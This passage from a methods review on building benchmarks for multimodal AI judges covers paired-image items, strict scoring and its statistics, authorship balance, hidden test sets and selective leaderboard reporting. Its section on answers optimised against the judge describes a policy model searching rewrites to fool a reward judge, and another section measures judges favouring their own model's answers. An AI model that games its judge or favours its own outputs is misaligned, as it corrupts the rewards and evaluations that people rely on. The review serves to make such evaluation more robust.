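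Models can reduce the work of building a benchmark. *NaturalBench* searched for pairs of photographs whose captions CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had confused. One collection gave about 2,000 such pairs, and human checkers kept 1,200. ChatGPT then wrote questions with different answers for the two photographs in each pair. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) reuses questions from an older benchmark, pairing multiple-choice items whose images and correct answers differ. That takes less work, but two randomly chosen images may differ so much that they are easy to tell apart at a glance.

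Programs can generate any number of exact pairs. In one plot by Ye and colleagues, the lowest point moves from (−1, −1) to (6, −1), so the answer to "What is its x-coordinate?" changes from −1 to 6. Such plots are a useful supplement but test only a narrow visual skill.

Builders can also edit a photograph, but the edit may leave traces. If the edited photograph always shows more cars, a judge could learn to pick the larger number whenever it detects editing. Builders should therefore process both photographs with the same tool and vary which answer the edit makes true. Ye and colleagues checked for a similar problem by training simple classifiers to tell the two versions of a scene apart, and accepted a test set only if the classifiers failed.

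Some items should also have a third image that differs from the first without changing the right answer, such as the four-car train from another angle. Ye and colleagues include such pairs in their training data. In a test of judges, these pairs would help expose verdicts that depend on irrelevant features such as brightness.

### Writing and labelling the answers

Inserting an error into a correct answer can leave a recognisable pattern, as in POVID. Paired images can avoid this. One model answers the same question about each of two photographs separately. If both answers are correct and contradict each other, each is wrong for the other photograph. Neither contains an inserted error, and the same model wrote both. No judge benchmark discussed so far builds its answers this way.

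Long answers need more care because they may mention other details that appear in only one photograph, giving the judge more chances to find the right answer. For the hardest items, the builders could edit the answers to differ in a single claim, and record claim-level labels for the rest.

The same structure can supply items where "unclear" is the wrong answer, which the "unclear" pairs in Multimodal RewardBench lack. For the question "Is the shop open?", one photograph could show a sign on the door and the other could hide it.

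People should label each photograph separately, without seeing a model's draft label. Goyal and colleagues had workers choose new photographs with a different answer from the original, but about 9% turned out to have the same majority answer. If such items stayed in a strictly scored benchmark, even a perfect judge could score only about 91%. *NaturalBench* kept a question only if two annotators independently chose the same answer, and let them mark questions as unanswerable.

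### Scoring and sampling error

The main score should be the share of items for which a judge gets every verdict right. The benchmark should also report the share of individual verdicts that are correct and the number of items where the judge shows a fixed preference for an answer or a position.

Strict scoring produces more noise for the same number of calls. With 250 items, a judge makes 1,000 verdicts. If it passes 55% of the items, the 95% margin of error is

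$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{250}} \approx 6.2 \text{ points}.$$

With 1,000 ordinary pairs and an accuracy of 86%, the margin of error is only 2.2 points. The strict score would need about 1,900 full items, about as many as *NaturalBench* has, to be equally precise.

MM-RLHF-RewardBench has a strict score, Acc+, which counts a sample as correct only if the judge ranks every pair of its answers correctly. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82.35% on single pairs and 65.22% on Acc+. Most of the Acc+ scores match fractions of 46, so the benchmark probably has about 46 samples. In that case, the margin of error for Claude's Acc+ score would be about 14 points.

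Comparing two judges on the same items gives more precision. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), which studies how the order of image and question affects answers, uses two methods suited to this on *NaturalBench*. McNemar's test uses only the items that one model passes and the other fails. The paired bootstrap repeatedly resamples the items and recalculates the difference in scores, keeping each item's four results together.

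Suppose that, out of 400 items, judge X alone passes 30 and judge Y alone passes 14, so their scores differ by 4 points. Treating the scores as independent would give a margin of error of about 7 points, and the difference would look like chance. But McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is reasonable evidence that X is better.

A benchmark also needs to compare models using the same number of verdicts per pair. R1-Reward scores 71.92% on VL-RewardBench with one verdict per pair and 76.46% with a majority vote over 15. *MR. Judge* (Pi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gain for its 7-billion-parameter judge, from 75.5% with one verdict to 79.5% with ten. A ranking that mixes single verdicts and votes partly measures how much computing each developer used.

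### Balancing who wrote the better answer

In a paired-image item, each answer is correct for one of the two images, so knowing who wrote an answer doesn't help predict the label. But a benchmark also needs ordinary pairs, because when the question is a matter of taste, a second image can't reverse which answer is better. Yasunaga and colleagues had one model write both answers in their knowledge and maths pairs. If two models write the answers, each should write the better one in half of the pairs.

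*You Only Judge Once* (2026) has data that could be balanced so that a judge can't score well just by favouring one model. Eight models answered each of 240 prompts about images, and people ranked all eight answers, which gives 28 pairs per prompt. If a strong model beat a weak one on 216 of the 240 prompts, a judge that recognised the strong model's style and always picked it would score 90% on the pairs of their answers. A balanced set would contain the weak model's 24 wins and a random 24 of the strong model's, so the same judge would score 50%.

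Balancing also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 5% of the 240 labels are wrong at random, and let $u$ be the number of prompts on which the weak model really gave the better answer:

$$0.95u + 0.05(240-u) = 24, \qquad u \approx 13.3.$$

About $0.05 \times 226.7 \approx 11$ of the weak model's 24 recorded wins would then be mistakes. A 5% error rate across the full set would make nearly half of these labels wrong, so new annotators should check every surprising win before it enters the balanced set.

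### Leaving out the judge's own family

A benchmark should also report each judge's score without pairs that its own model family helped to write, label or select. Comparing these scores across families can be misleading, because the excluded pairs may differ in difficulty. If GPT models make subtle mistakes, for example, pairs with GPT answers are hard, and leaving them out only for GPT judges would raise those judges' scores. Two judges should therefore be compared only on pairs that involve neither of their families.

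This leaves fewer pairs. If eight families write equal shares of the answers and every pair has authors from two families, the share that excludes two given families is

$$\frac{\binom{6}{2}}{\binom{8}{2}} = \frac{15}{28} \approx 54\%.$$

The builders can plan for this by collecting about twice as many pairs. They should also publish each judge's accuracy for every author family, so readers can make other comparisons.

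Paired images can also test directly for self-preference. The judge's own model writes one answer and an unrelated model writes the other. Each answer is right for one of the two photographs, so a perfect judge picks its own model's answer in exactly half of the verdicts. If the judge picks it in 58% of them, it favours something about that answer, perhaps only its length. If judges unrelated to either model pick that same answer in 53% of verdicts, the remaining 5 points are better evidence of self-preference. The photographs determine which answer is right, so a bias that all the judges share can't change the standard, as it could if a panel's verdicts set it.

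### Answers optimised against the judge

Benchmarks with fixed answers don't measure how well a judge performs once a policy is optimized to exploit the judge's errors. VL-RewardBench comes closest to measuring this, with a separate test of how well judges choose among eight answers. A harder test could have another model rewrite the wrong answer many times and keep the version that the judge scores highest.

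Even rare errors become important under such a search. If each rewrite has an independent 2% chance of fooling the judge, the chance that at least one of 64 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 73\%.$$

Real rewrites resemble one another, so the true figure could be much lower. The benchmark should therefore report accuracy after 1, 8 and 64 attempts instead of predicting it from ordinary accuracy.

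If the attacking model rewrote only wrong answers this way, a judge could learn to reject anything that sounded optimised. Paired images prevent this. The model rewrites "Six" to win with the four-car photograph and "Four" to win with the six-car photograph, without changing either number. The judge then sees both rewritten answers with both photographs. Each answer is right for one photograph and wrong for the other, so a judge that rejected optimised-sounding answers would also reject correct ones. People must check that the rewritten answers still make the same claims. The attacks can include self-praise, but self-praise also needs the paired controls with neutral sentences.

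The most demanding test optimises answers against each judge separately, but then every judge scores different answers. A second set of answers, optimised against a few open judges and then fixed, would allow direct comparisons and show whether attacks on one judge also work on others, though neither set would replace a real training run.

### Hidden items and new editions

A developer can train on public test items, on purpose or by accident. Goyal and colleagues divided their test set into four parts, kept one in reserve, and added about 18,000 question-image pairs to help detect suspicious results. A judge benchmark could similarly publish a practice set and keep the test set hidden.

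Testing a closed judge would send the hidden set's images, questions and answers to its developer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that developers who provide their model through their own online interface can likewise collect every prompt that Chatbot Arena sends to it. The judge's developer would not receive the labels, but people could easily recreate them.

Training on data from the same source as a benchmark can raise a model's score even if the data doesn't contain the test items. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that when the share of Arena data in a model's training mix was raised from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test designed to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena's operators objected that this is weak evidence about a site with human voters and new prompts, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge. A hidden benchmark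 for judges would be more like ArenaHard than the Arena, because its items are fixed.

The items therefore need regular replacement. *NaturalBench* has a repeatable procedure for this, which its team used to add questions based on newer image collections and questions in Chinese and Hindi. Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable, because one edition may be harder. Benchmark builders could estimate the difference in difficulty by running the same few open-weight judges on every edition.

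Hidden items are harder to audit. Chen and colleagues found that "unclear" was always the right answer in one part of Multimodal RewardBench, which they could do only because its pairs are public. The organisers could publish each edition when they retire it, along with every judge's verdicts. At launch, they could publish a random sample of the items and a cryptographic hash of the rest. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so outsiders could later confirm that the retired items were the original ones. Until then, outsiders would have to trust the organisers or an auditor with access.

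### Limits on submissions and selective reporting

Hiding the items doesn't stop a developer from testing many versions of a judge and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta on Chatbot Arena before the release of Llama 4 in 2025, and 16 more on the Arena's vision leaderboard. The paper also measured the effect of luck by submitting the same small model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

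LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals of these scores overlap, so the gap is within ordinary noise. But this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. LMArena, which ran the site and now calls itself Arena, had a better argument about the size of the effect. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new users vote. The simulated gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are much larger but depend on an assumed spread between variants. They are also inconsistent, since one passage gives about 100 points for ten variants and another gives about 50 for twenty.

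The two sides also disagree about what selection does. LMArena argued that private testing helps developers find their best model, which benefits users too. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, responded to LMArena's first statements by arguing that keeping the other scores private encourages gaming and deprives the public of useful information. Both effects can occur at once, because the highest score usually reflects some quality and some luck. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena was defending its own site and some of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which submits models to the site.

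*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends publishing every score, with no withdrawals, and allowing each developer perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena's April policy (2026) still lets developers test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. However, a pre-release score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and developers can't stop the testing of a released model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also asks for fairer sampling. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), models with higher scores appeared more often. The 2026 policy typically samples models uniformly, with exceptions for new and leading models.

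New votes can't correct a score on a fixed set of items. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good judges whose errors are unrelated. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. On 250 strict items, with a standard error of 3.15 points, the winner's score would be too high by about

$$1.54 \times 3.15 \approx 4.8 \text{ points}.$$

With three submissions, the gain would still be about 2.7 points. Variants of one judge make many of the same errors, so the real gain is probably smaller. Limiting submissions therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Retesting the winner on unused items would remove the bias from its new score, and publishing all the scores would show how many attempts came before the retest.

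### Scripts, corrections and developers as graders

Scoring errors can inflate results even when nobody games the benchmark. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* has a published macro average of 70.0% on VL-RewardBench, based on 84.7% for general questions, 62.5% for hallucination and 62.9% for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues printed these figures in their comparison. Pi and colleagues later left out the general and hallucination scores for both this model and another judge, CAREVL, because an outdated script had mixed up parts of the two categories.

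The mix-up doesn't affect the overall score of 65.8%, but it can affect the macro average. From the overall and reasoning scores, the model's accuracy on the other two categories combined is

$$\frac{0.658 \times 1250 - 0.629 \times 318}{932} \approx 66.8\%.$$

If both categories had this accuracy, the macro average would be 65.5% instead of 70.0%. The correct figure is unknown without the individual verdicts, so the model's lead by this measure may not be real.

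Copying can introduce errors too. Pi and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination score as 50.5%, while Zhang and colleagues list it as 55.0%. Only 55.0% is consistent with the macro average of 53.6% that both papers report. Benchmark maintainers should publish every verdict in a machine-readable file, give the scoring script a version number, and recalculate old results after a correction. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) is a useful example. An October 2026 entry explains that the rules for one score had sometimes flagged correct actions as failures, and describes the new method.

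Developers who test their own models on a benchmark they built make many choices that could affect the result, even if they act in good faith. Multimodal RewardBench comes from Meta, and Meta's Llama models both generated some of its answers and served as judges. Llama didn't come first, so there is no sign that Meta benefited. Still, an independent group should run the official tests, with the same prompt for every judge. The benchmark's paper should state which companies' models were used to generate, filter or label the items.

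Fixing the rules in advance also limits such choices. Ye and colleagues set the numerical thresholds for a valid test before generating 450 new scenes. They then reported the results for all three difficulty levels, although only one met every criterion.

### How the existing benchmarks compare

| Benchmark | Image that reverses the label | What earns credit | Control for authorship | Selected or optimised answers |
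|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLM-as-a-Judge | No | One comparison | No | No |
| VL-RewardBench | No | Majority of five runs in random order | No | Separate best-of-8 test |
| Multimodal RewardBench | No | One comparison in random order | One author per pair in knowledge and maths | No |
| M-JudgeBench | No | One comparison | Separate scores for same-model pairs | No |
| *Multi-Crit* | No | Every criterion for a pair | Some same-model pairs | No |
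| MMRB2 | No | Agreement with people on a pair | Separate scores for same-model pairs | Separate comparison with later task results |
| *MM-JudgeBias* | No, only unrelated images | Suitable change in a score | Not needed, one answer at a time | No |
| Khanbayov and Kurban's test | Yes, by editing | Change in a verdict | Not needed, same text with both images | No |

None of these benchmarks has a hidden test set that its builders regularly replace. The newer ones have better controls for authorship, and Hu and colleagues drew the answers for MMRB2 from 23 models and agents, which limits the influence of any one of them. But in most, a judge can still get a pair right without using the image.

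The owners of existing benchmarks could make some of these improvements without collecting new data. They could require correct verdicts in both orders, publish all verdicts and leave out related models. Testing both orders would roughly double the number of calls for a judge that now sees each pair once. Paired images require new data and more human checking, so a team with a limited budget could start with a few hundred. That would be enough to identify a judge that mostly ignores the image, but not to rank two good judges whose scores are a few points apart.
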